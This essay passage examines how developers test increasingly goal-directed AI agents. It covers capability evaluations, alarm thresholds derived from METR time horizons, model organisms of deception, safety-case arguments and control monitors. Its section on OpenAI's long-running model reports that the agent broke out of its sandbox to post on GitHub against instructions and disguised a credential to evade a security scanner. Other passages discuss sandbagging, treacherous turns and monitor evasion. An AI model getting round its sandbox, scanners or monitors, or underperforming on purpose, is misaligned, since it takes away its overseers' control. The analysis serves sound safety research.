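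Testers usually cannot test the harm directly, so they use proxy tasks, which are safer tasks that require the same abilities. Some are multiple-choice questions or open questions that experts mark. In others, the agent carries out part of a harmful plan on an isolated computer. For misuse, testers can also run an uplift trial, which measures how much better people do at a difficult task with the AI's help. Shah and colleagues prefer tasks with milestones to a simple pass or fail, because partial success shows how fast a model is approaching the threshold.

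Testers also have to get the model to perform as well as it can, which is called elicitation. They may train it further on similar tasks, improve its instructions, or give it tools and more time to think. On one cybersecurity benchmark, tools and step-by-step reasoning, among other techniques, raised performance as much as 20-fold. A tester who skips this work may record a model as harmless when a determined user could make it dangerous. Testers have no obvious point to stop at, since someone can always find another improvement.

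If the model still scores poorly, the developers can argue that it is too weak to cause the harm, which is one kind of safety case. This avoids part of Cohen's dilemma, because an agent that is unable to escape won't do so even if it wants to. However, a capable agent could fail the tests on purpose. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a check for this in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, in which another AI reviewed the model's written reasoning. The review found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. The check depends on what the model writes, and a more careful deceiver might leave its intentions out.

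High scores are harder to interpret than low ones. A model that answers hard questions about viruses may still be unable to work out why an experiment failed. A model that can work this out for an expert may be little help to a beginner who doesn't know what to ask. Developers tend to write a harder test once models score well on the current one, and they can keep doing this for a long time without agreeing that a model is dangerous.

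Testers also learn little about goal-directedness from these evaluations, because they measure only capability. Once models are able to cause the harm, testers can no longer rely on low scores as evidence of safety and have to study the models' propensity to cause it.

### How far below the danger level to set the alarm

Nobody can run these evaluations all the time, so a model might cross the danger level between tests. Developers therefore set a lower warning level, and Shah and colleagues call the gap between the two a safety buffer. Some measure it in months and others in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. When a model reaches the warning level, developers are supposed to prepare protections before it reaches the danger level. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends testing both at the critical level and within a margin of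 it, and agreeing on the threshold while designing the test, before results come in.

METR's work makes it possible to calculate how large the gap should be. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in human working time, that an agent is predicted to complete with a given reliability. Testers pay skilled professionals to attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and record how long the successful attempts take. They also run an AI agent six times on each task and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%.

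Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that this length now doubles about every 3.6 months. If developers test the best available model every three months, the worst case is that one model scores just under the alarm and nobody acts. Three months later, the best model can complete tasks 2^(3/3.6), or about 1.8, times as long. To keep that model at or below the danger level, the alarm must be set no higher than 1/1.8, or 56%, of that level. With six months between tests, the length grows about 3.2-fold, so the alarm must be set just under 32% of the danger level.

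In general, if *D* is the danger level, *t* the time between tests and *T* the doubling time, the alarm level *W* must satisfy

*W* ≤ *D* × 2^(−*t*/*T*)

The doubling time matters a great deal. From 2019 to 2025 it was about seven months, as METR (2026) calculated in January.

| Time between tests | Highest alarm level, doubling every 3.6 months | Highest alarm level, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
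| 1 month | 82.5% | 90.6% |
| 3 months | 56.1% | 74.3% |
| 6 months | 31.5% | 55.2% |
| 12 months | 9.9% | 30.5% |

Developers who trusted the older trend and tested every three months would have set the alarm at about 74% of the danger level. At the newer rate, if a model scored just below that alarm, its successor would be 32% above the danger level by the next test.

Even the figures for the faster trend are too high, because they only guarantee that the alarm goes off by the time a model reaches the danger level. One of METR's test runs takes at least a week or two, and developers then need time to build protections. If testing took two weeks and building the protections took two months, an alarm for quarterly tests would have to allow for five and a half months of growth, which would lower it to 35% of the danger level.

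Allowing for measurement error lowers the alarm threshold further. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less certain. If the human times were all wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Suppose, for illustration, that danger began at tasks of 100 hours in true human time. The quarterly alarm would be set at 56 hours, or at 24 hours to allow for an error of that size. The best public models had already reached up to 27 hours in November 2026.

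Developers' own policies can be much vaguer than this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that one developer promises to test more often if progress makes its safety buffer inadequate, but does not say how large the buffer is or what determines how often it tests. In its GPT-5 evaluation, METR built in a margin differently, by considering whether near-future models, as well as GPT-5 itself, would pose a risk of catastrophic loss of control.

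The formula assumes smooth growth, but growth comes in jumps when companies release new models. It also needs a danger level, and nobody has shown that any particular number of hours marks one. Task length is only a proxy for goal-directedness. METR warns that a time horizon isn't the length of time an AI can work on its own, since agents often finish a task several times faster than people do. Long tasks usually require some persistence, because fixing one fault reveals the next. But an agent that writes a whole program correctly at the first attempt gets credit for a long task without having had to persist, and its score doesn't show whether it would use a stray password.

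Skill at long software tasks may not carry over to other work either. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff considered none of them useful. A developer who relied on task length alone could therefore warn of some dangers too early and others too late.

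### What happened with OpenAI's long-running model

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes how the company worked in small steps with a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. OpenAI allowed limited, monitored use inside the company, and the model then did things that existing tests had not revealed.

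Earlier models usually stopped and reported back when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but contest entrants were told to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, the closed environment meant to block outside access, and submitted its results on GitHub.

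In another case, the model tried to get private solutions that other systems had submitted to the problem it was working on. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised a login credential so the scanner would not recognise it. It wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It found that models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and trained this one to remember them better. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately, and that can pause the work and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then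 restored limited access, and several weeks later had seen no serious circumvention.

OpenAI presents this as a success for testing in small steps. Because no set of tests can anticipate everything, OpenAI released the model to a few people first, watched it, and fixed it before giving more people access. The failures did little harm and led to tests that nobody had thought to write before.

A critic can point to the same events as proof that the earlier tests missed the problem. The model was already in use when people discovered its persistence by watching it break out. OpenAI closed the GitHub submission quickly, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-breaking entries cite it, including one submitted by a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. The submission revealed a harmless trick for training small models, but if it had revealed something dangerous, closing it would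 have come too late.

The episode is good evidence that close observation can catch an agent that misbehaves openly. It is much weaker evidence about an agent that hides what it is doing, because this agent explained its workarounds in writing. The replay has a similar weakness, because it used situations in which the model was already known to misbehave, and the next surprise may come in a new one. The critic is also right that a step is small only if the limits on access hold, and in this episode they did not hold completely.

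### Making misaligned AI on purpose

Developers can also study dangerous goals without waiting for them to appear. They can deliberately give a bad trait to a small or weak AI, which researchers call a model organism. The term comes from biology, where researchers study human diseases in mice and fruit flies. Hubinger and colleagues proposed the method at Anthropic because researchers need some models they know to be deceptive, since a skilled deceiver would evade detection.

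One of the proposed experiments tests for a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it has been released and then pursues another goal. Researchers tell a model to pursue a hidden aim, such as telling users that it hates them. They label every training conversation as training, and tell the model that a different label will mean it is in real use. They give it a private space for reasoning, which they remove before scoring its answers. They then train the model by rewarding answers that look helpful, harmless and honest. Afterwards, they switch the label and check whether the model pursues the hidden aim.

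If a model misbehaves when instructed to, researchers make the set-up less artificial. They might train the behaviour into the model so that it no longer needs the instruction, then remove the labels so that it has to infer whether it is in training. A model that misbehaves only when told to proves that the behaviour is possible. If it still misbehaves after its developers trained against it, that suggests ordinary development could produce the same problem. As part of this escalating test at low capability, researchers can also vary how much information a model has about its situation, or how much it reasons before acting, and record where misbehaviour begins.

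Researchers also use these models to test safety methods. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used four kinds of them to find out whether one family of training methods amplifies or suppresses bad traits. To study flattery, for example, the researchers trained a model only on conversations in which the user was right and the model agreed, then checked whether it would also agree with users who were wrong.

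However, a model deliberately trained to deceive may differ from one that becomes deceptive without such training. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why researchers who had hoped to test lie detectors on model organisms became less hopeful. The standard way of training these models shapes their actions and not their beliefs, so it may produce a simple habit of saying false things instead of a strategy for misleading someone. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites a finding by Szablewski and colleagues that what researchers learn from looking inside such models depends strongly and unpredictably on the training recipe. A detector that works on one deliberately misaligned model may therefore fail on another with the same bad trait.

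Others object that the whole practice resembles gain-of-function research, in which biologists alter a virus to give it a new ability, such as infecting another species. They do this to learn which mutations to look out for, but an accident could start the kind of epidemic they meant to prevent. *Three types of model organism* accepts part of the comparison. It distinguishes natural model organisms, where researchers make an ordinary change to training and watch what happens, from constructed ones, where they try hard to create the AI they are worried about. It says the constructed kind "looks a bit like gain-of-function research".

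Defenders reply that a new virus would probably never exist if nobody made it, whereas companies are training powerful AI models anyway, and some of these may turn out misaligned without anyone intending it. The case for studying new viruses in a laboratory would also be much stronger if large companies were already putting them into the water supply.

This reply works for traits that ordinary training might produce. It does not justify building an AI that wants people to suffer, for example, because nobody is likely to make one by accident. It also does not make experiments safer, since a misaligned agent that escapes is just as dangerous if researchers made it deliberately. For safety, Hubinger and colleagues relied on the models' limited abilities. In 2023 the best models still failed tests of whether they could copy themselves and survive without help. The researchers also planned only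 to adjust existing models and not to release the results. They recommended working early, with the smallest models that could show each failure.

That was a reasonable answer in 2023. It is less reassuring for the newest models, some of which got into real outside systems during tests in 2026. Testing only older and weaker models is safer, but it teaches researchers less about the models people are worried about.

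### Whether preventing small failures leads to larger ones

In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne describe a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. With it she would climb higher and fall further, so it would be kinder to refuse and let her break a few bones now. They argue that AI may be in the same position. If a failure is certain, if it will be worse the more powerful AI is when it happens, and if safety measures postpone it, then safety measures make the outcome worse.

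A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the damage from a first failure doubles every year, and let *p* be the chance of failure in any year that begins without one. If development never stops and *p* is above one half, the expected damage, in units of the first year's damage, is

*p* / (2*p* − 1)

With *p* at 80%, this value is 1.33. Safety measures that cut *p* to 60% raise the value to 3, because the failure tends to come later and do more harm.

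Someone who favours small steps might argue that a developer whose safeguards quietly correct every minor fault could learn nothing about a model's goals until a much stronger model fails. They might therefore prefer to let weak models misbehave where people can watch, and to study the results before adding protections.

Cappelen and colleagues do not draw that conclusion. They argue against safety measures, not for testing, and they define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths (though they say other definitions would work). They also reject the reply that people learn from failures. If chalk is a bad idea on one climb, they say, it is a bad idea on every climb. They add that human institutions learn slowly and that powerful AI would require almost perfect safety. Even if safety kept pace with danger on average, it would sometimes fall behind, and a single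 lapse could be catastrophic.

Their point about repeated climbs is weak because it assumes that the next climb will be like the last one, when learning is supposed to make it different. They admit they have no conclusive argument against the view that a bad enough first failure would end the climbing altogether. Their points about slow institutions and near-perfect safety are stronger, and apply to any plan that relies on developers fixing each problem in time.

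The conclusion also depends heavily on failure being certain. If development stops after two years and the other numbers stay the same, expected damage is 1.12 without the extra safety measures and 1.08 with them, so the measures now help slightly. They raise the chance of no failure in either year from 4% to 16%.

Testing in small steps makes most sense for developers who are prepared to stop. If they respond to every warning sign with a repair and then build a stronger model, the repairs may help them reach dangerous levels of goal-directedness. OpenAI's response to its long-running model could be seen as a safeguard or as a repair of this kind, since the new monitor makes another escape less likely but also allows staff to keep using a more persistent model.

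## The view that a safety argument must come before the test

Some researchers think developers should have to show that a test is safe before running it, rather than continuing in small steps until they see a warning sign. Developers would write down how a planned test could go wrong and why it won't, then let other people look for flaws in the argument. They would run only the tests covered by a convincing argument, however well earlier tests had gone.

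This policy is less restrictive than Cohen's ban, because developers could build and test strongly goal-directed AI whenever they could justify it. How much the two policies differ in practice depends on how often developers could provide that justification.

### Defining goal-directedness before measuring it

Some supporters of this view argue that nobody can test for a dangerous level of goal-directedness without a definition precise enough to compare how goal-directed two systems are. They argue that the most obvious definition fails because everything meets it, even a rock. Decision theorists often describe an agent's goals with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the agent values it. On the obvious definition, a system is goal-directed if it acts so as to make that number as high as possible. Any system does this under a utility function that gives a value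 of 1 to exactly what the system did and 0 to anything else it might have done.

A useful definition therefore has to exclude rigged goals like the rock's, perhaps by counting only simple ones. Knowing a system's goal should also help an observer predict its behaviour better than ordinary physics would, and this advantage should grow with how goal-directed the system is. The definition has to account for how far ahead the system looks, and to separate having a goal from being good at reaching it.

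These requirements may not fit on one scale. Suppose one agent plans a year ahead but gives up at the first obstacle, while another plans only an hour ahead but tries every way around an obstacle. Neither is clearly more goal-directed. If many pairs of systems are like this, MacDermott is right to doubt that there is a single scale, and "below the danger threshold" may have no definite meaning.

Anyone who wants to regulate AI by a goal-directedness score should take this argument seriously, but it is a weaker reason to put off all testing. People made useful thermometers before they had a good theory of heat, and a tester can record whether an agent used a stray password without deciding what a goal is. Researchers also judge definitions by whether they fit clear cases, and experiments are a good source of such cases.

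A more practical version of the view requires no definition and focuses on what developers would have to show about one system, in one place, for one period of time.

### How a safety case is put together

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Six UK industries already use them. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) worked out how AI developers could do the same. Developers would aim to show that the chance of a catastrophe during a fixed period is below an agreed limit, such as 0.1%, with stricter limits for worse catastrophes.

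Developers begin by describing everything they plan to run, including the software around the model and the people who review its work. They then replace the vague promise that nothing terrible will happen with a list of specific outcomes to rule out, such as the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) leaving the company's servers. Next they defend their assumptions about the setting, for instance that no outsider can steal the weights.

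After that they divide the system into parts small enough to analyse, such as one agent and the program that monitors it. They argue that no part could cause any of the listed outcomes alone, and then that the parts could not do so together. This last step is easy to neglect, but an agent watched too closely to copy its weights all at once might manage it with help from a thousand others, each moving a small piece. A diagram connects each claim to the claims and evidence that support it, so a reader can see which other claims lose support if one of them turns out to be false.

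A safety case also expires on a set date and can fail sooner. Clymer and colleagues want auditors to keep checking the case and to withdraw approval if new evidence undermines it. They also recommend that someone write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous. That seems wise, because the people who write a safety case usually want to go ahead.

Most of their paper is about deploying AI, but they count some tests as deployment inside the company. One example is testing a system in a less secure environment than before, which happens in an escalating test each time the testers loosen a safeguard.

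### Four kinds of argument

The simplest safety case is an inability argument, which uses low scores on dangerous capability evaluations to show that the system is too weak to cause the harm. The argument has to hold in any realistic setting, even if the system ends up on an unwatched server with plenty of computing power. The developers must argue that the system won't acquire the ability later. They must also argue that their red team, the people who play the attacker, is about as good as the system and its users at finding dangerous strategies.

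The main advantage is that nobody needs to know the system's goals. The usual weakness is poor elicitation. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* gives an example from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for its model Sonnet 3.6 on some of these tasks, but METR had already achieved 0.51 with the same model.

Inability arguments also stop working as systems improve. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that had defeated every public model METR had tested, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. But it based this partly on the general trend and on what Anthropic had told it, because it had too few tasks that were hard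 enough.

Once a system is strong enough to cause harm, developers can turn to a control argument, which is that safeguards would stop it from doing so. They assume that the system will use the best strategy it has, and a red team tries such strategies against the safeguards. This directly answers Cohen's dilemma, because a system that fakes good behaviour gets no credit for it. But the red team has to think of whatever the system would think of. People can do this for a system that is worse than they are at breaking into computers, but will find it much harder for one that is better.

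In a trustworthiness argument, developers claim that the system could cause harm but won't. They observe it in many situations and argue that it will keep behaving the same way. But real use may differ from the tests, if only because millions of users put more effort into tricking a model than a few testers can. Some rare inputs, which Clymer and colleagues call black swans, may also make the system behave terribly but never come up in testing.

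One way round these problems is to argue that a system would cause a catastrophe only if it were deliberately waiting for a chance to misbehave, and then show that it isn't. Another is to examine the network's internals to find out whether the system regards its own actions as harmful. Clymer and colleagues think both would probably require fundamental research advances. METR (2026) found a simpler problem in March when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sabotage its work. METR mainly disagreed about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment tests were, because the model might have recognised them as tests.

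Finally, developers could rely on the judgement of other AIs, which Clymer and colleagues call deference. Anthropic already has Claude review its risk assessments. In August 2026 Claude objected that the company had withheld one of the most informative incidents about alignment, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic called the criticism fair. Claude's review was a useful second opinion, but people still made the decision. To hand the decision over, developers would first need a trustworthiness argument for the adviser, which is the hardest argument to make.

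Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely first on arguments from inability, then on control, then on trustworthiness and finally on deference as systems become more powerful. They rated sixteen example arguments for practicality, strength and scalability, and none received the top rating on all three.

Goal-directedness matters far more to some of these arguments than to others. A developer who can show that a system is too weak or too well confined to cause serious harm doesn't need to know how persistently the system pursues its goals. The level at which goal-directedness becomes dangerous is crucial when developers want to trust a capable system with real access.

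### A safety case for one test

Consider again the agent with a machine learning research project. Suppose its developers have run an older model for two days at a time on a sealed cluster of computers. They now want to run a stronger one for two weeks, with too few GPUs and a password left where the model will find it. A short safety case for this test might contain the following:

- The setting is one copy of the model, running for 14 days on a cluster with no connection to any other network. The password opens a decoy server inside the cluster.
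- The outcomes to rule out are that the model acts on an outside computer, that its weights leave the cluster, or that someone runs its code elsewhere without checking it.
- The main claim is that the model could not bring about any of these even if it tried. The cluster has no way out, and a monitor would stop the run as soon as the model looked for one.
- The evidence is an inspection of the cluster, failed escape attempts by security staff and by the older model, and 30 drills in which the monitor caught a planted attack every time.
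- The developers assume that staff follow the rules, and that the new model is not much better at breaking out than the people and the model that already tried.
- The case lapses after 14 days. It lapses sooner if any traffic leaves the cluster, the monitor goes down, someone changes the set-up, or the model does better than forecast on a separate hacking test.

The claim most likely to fail is that the model is isolated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during security tests built by an outside partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed a set of transcripts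 from runs that also had internet access, and the company did not find the fourth incident, which dated from January, until August.

A safety case for those tests would probably have included the claim that the environment was isolated, with the partner's design as evidence. The design would have been the wrong evidence, because the fault lay in how the environment was set up. Better evidence would come from an ordinary program inside the cluster that constantly tries to reach the internet and raises an alarm if it succeeds.

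An example with invented numbers shows how much this claim affects the estimated risk. Suppose the cluster has a 1 in 50 chance of containing a hidden gap, and the monitor misses one escape attempt in ten. If the model is certain to try to escape, the chance of an escape is 0.2%, twice the 0.1% limit. If the developers can also show that the model has only a 1 in 10 chance of trying, the risk falls to 0.02%.

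This multiplication assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If the mistake that opens the network also routes traffic around the monitor, the monitor is no help when it is needed, and the risk is back at 0.2%, even for the model that probably wouldn't try.

### Why clean runs are not enough

A developer might prefer to skip the argument and just run the test many times. If the true chance of failure in each run is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually treat a failure rate as ruled out if it would have produced such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the one for which

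(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 clean runs, for example, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. The table gives the total running time if each run takes two weeks.

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate still possible | Total running time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 1.2 years |
| 300 | 1% | 11.5 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 115 years |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 115,000 years |

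Developers can run many copies at once, so 3,000 runs is feasible. But even with 1,000 copies, three million runs would take 115 years.

The danger of such testing is a bigger problem than its cost. If the true failure rate were one in a million, three million runs would have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. If the failure is an AI escaping human control, the developers would probably cause the disaster while trying to show that it was rare enough. They could expect to see no failures only if the true rate were much lower than the one they were trying to establish.

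The formula also overstates what they would learn, because runs of the same model are rarely independent and many give the model no chance to fail. After the four incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. But the first stage of the search flagged signs of internet access in only 9.2 million of them, so the result doesn't establish that the failure rate is below one in 100 million.

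Developers can learn more from fewer trials by testing each safeguard separately. By the same formula, 30 drills without a miss suggest that the monitor misses at most about 10% of attempts. If inspectors checked 150 clusters set up in the same way and found no gaps, at most 2% of such clusters are likely to have one. Multiplying these limits gives 0.2%, after 180 trials in which nothing dangerous could happen. To reach 0.2% by running the whole test would take 1,500 clean runs. (The combined result is slightly less certain, since either limit could be wrong.)

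The drills cover only the attacks that staff thought of, and the multiplication again assumes that the safeguards fail independently. Testing each safeguard separately can't show whether they do. Someone has to understand how the safeguards are connected, and I think this is the best reason to insist on an argument before the test.

### The objection that the argument is circular

To argue that a model is safe to run for two weeks, developers would like to know what it does over that time, which they can learn only by running the test. Critics conclude that requiring the argument first would either stop the research or force developers to base the argument on guesses.

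Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, raises a similar worry in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra thinks talk of verifying safety cases is "putting the cart before the horse". Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught their models to do well on those tests. Their claims about risk are also too vague to prove or disprove. Cotra would rather leave shared standards for later and have outside investigators form hypotheses about the risk, test them in many ways, and publish as much of the evidence as they can.

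The objection is much stronger against some safety cases than others. A trustworthiness argument depends on evidence about behaviour that nobody has seen yet. An inability argument requires tests of the new model's abilities, but these can be short and run in a sealed laboratory. A control argument depends mostly on facts about the cluster and the monitor, and people and older models can supply much of that evidence before the new model runs. Developers can therefore start with control arguments and use the results to build other kinds.

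Supporters also reply that each safety case has to cover only the next step. The case for a two-week test can draw on the results of the two-day tests and on reasons to think the longer test won't be very different. The first case in the series would be for a model so weak that nobody doubts it is harmless.

This is a good reply, but the risks add up across tests. If each safety case allows a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, a series of 100 tests has a 9.5% chance of causing one. To keep the risk of the whole series to 1%, each case would have to show that its test's risk is no more than about 0.01%. Smaller steps make each argument easier, but they require more tests and so a stricter limit for each.

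The reply also assumes that what happens at one step predicts what will happen at the next. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". Developers could try to show that the next step will bring no sudden change, but nobody knows how to do this reliably. It seems more realistic to rely on safeguards that would hold even if a sudden change happened.

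A series of cases like this looks a lot like testing in small steps, but the two approaches differ when evidence is missing. If nobody has seen a warning sign but nobody can explain why the next test is safe, developers who favour small steps would go on, while those who require an argument would stop.

### What METR made of Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's August 2026 report makes such an argument about real models. Its section on misalignment contains eight claims, which combine several of the kinds of argument that Clymer and colleagues describe. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm. It thinks a model is very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment in all contexts, and it expects little harm from unnoticed misalignment that appears only in some. It also argues that its safeguards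 would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of these cases, but calls this only "somewhat likely" for unnoticed misalignment that is present in all contexts. The remaining claims are that Anthropic has considered the right threats and that the risk of someone deliberately making a model misaligned is low.

METR reviewed this section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples left out of the public version, they also thought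 Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing and the conclusions did not change. Still, whatever else the report contains, reviewers who accept a conclusion mainly because the models are limited are relying on an inability argument, which better models will undermine.

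This already seems to be happening. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

An earlier case had a more basic problem with its evidence. In February, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development, based partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) found that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but it agreed because of what had come to light since the release,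 including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

Under a strict rule that the argument must come first, that safety case would have failed and Anthropic would have had to delay the release. Anthropic could not have known from its survey that the model would turn out to be harmless in this respect, or that experience would soon supply the missing evidence. A critic could call the delay pointless because both of these happened, but with a more dangerous model the evidence would have come too late.

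### What developers have to do before an internal test

The United States now has voluntary official guidance on testing. In October 2026, the national standards institute (NIST) and two security agencies (NSA and CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.) The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, describes it as the most detailed federal guidance so far on securing the environments where developers test AI.

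Several of the ten practices in the guidance would produce the evidence that a control argument needs, though none of them is to write a safety case. Under the guidance, developers should give agents only the access a task requires, limit network connections to an approved list, and be able to shut an agent down quickly. They should design their security assuming that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in it. They should also have people and AI systems attack the safeguards before relying on them, but use AI attackers only where a stray action could not harm critical systems.

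The agencies also define a near-miss as an event in which an agent does not break through a control but foreseeably could have. Another of the ten practices is to check and strengthen containment after an incident before letting agents resume work. This is similar to a safety case that lapses after an unexpected event and has to be renewed. The practices do not include a step in which somebody argues that all these measures together make a particular test safe enough to run.

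Clymer and colleagues cite a bill that California lawmakers considered in 2024, under which developers would have made a "positive safety determination" that a model had no hazardous capabilities. The governor vetoed a later version of the bill.

Anthropic began writing risk reports voluntarily. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) presented *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for obligations that company policy might later impose. It covered models that Anthropic had already released. The August 2026 report describes a review that takes place before the company uses a model internally, and it covers an unreleased system called Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. But The Next Web reports that Model 2 had not been through all the tests Anthropic runs before a release. A safety argument can therefore cover a model inside the company while some of the usual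 evidence is still missing.

It is also unclear how far such reviews bind a company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays two criticisms from Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies on safety grounds. Calvin says the latest version of Anthropic's policy dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop, on its own if necessary, when it can't give enough assurance about risk. He also says a separate compliance framework has no binding rules on how the company uses its models internally. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended both as necessary for flexibility.

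Companies do sometimes slow down voluntarily. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training in 2026 to improve safety. But a rule that the safety argument must come first matters most when a company wants to continue and can't show that doing so is safe. Anthropic's dropped commitment would have applied in that situation.

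## Whether goal-directedness can be measured on a scale

A limit on agency needs a specific value, and so does an alarm set below the danger threshold. Setting either requires a scale that measures how much more goal-directed one system is than another. Scores on that scale must also mean the same thing for different models, or a limit chosen for this year's systems will be useless for next year's.

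Researchers have developed two scales of goal-directedness in enough detail to try them. One measures how well a system's behavior can be predicted from a goal, and the other measures how much of its ability a system uses on a task.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

In the exchange with Gillen, MacDermott doubted that goal-directedness varies along a single scale, but has also helped to develop something like one. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people may credit a thing with goals when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), quantifies how much this helps.

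Take a mouse in the middle of a corridor. Cheese lies to the left half the time and to the right the other half, and the mouse can tell which. An observer who assumes that the mouse moves at random gives each direction a probability of one half. An observer who assumes that it wants cheese can usually do better, but should allow for mistakes. MacDermott and colleagues therefore use a model of noisy pursuit, in which an agent in situation *s* takes action *d* with probability

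π_β(*d* | *s*) = e^(β*U*(*d*, *s*)) / Σ e^(β*U*(*d*′, *s*))

Here *U*(*d*, *s*) is how well the action *d* serves the goal on average, and the sum runs over all the actions *d*′ available to the agent. In longer tasks, *U* must also account for later choices. The number β sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and at high β it almost always chooses the best one. Of all the ways of choosing that do equally well at the goal, this rule is the most random, so the observer assumes as little as possible about the agent beyond its goal and its level of success.

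The observer then picks the β that fits the mouse best. With *n* actions to choose from, the score is the average improvement over a random guess:

MEG = max over β of the average of [log₂ π_β(*d* | *s*) − log₂(1/*n*)]

If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the observer can predict every move with certainty, and the score is log₂ 1 − log₂ ½ = 1 bit. If it goes to the cheese 90% of the time, the best model expects exactly that, and the score is

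0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 + 1 = 0.53 bits

| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Score in bits |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.53 |
| 0% | 1 |

The last two rows look odd because β can be negative, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues reply that consistent avoidance doesn't happen by chance either, and that one can instead give such a mouse a negative score. A safety tester would want to know whether the mouse was seeking the cheese or avoiding it.

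Their measure also addresses the objection that even a rock can be described as having the goal of doing whatever it does. The observer has to name the outcomes that the goal might concern, and a system always scores zero for outcomes it cannot affect. But if the observer names the system's own actions as the outcome, any perfectly predictable system can get the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes, so the tester has to look at the text's effects on the world.

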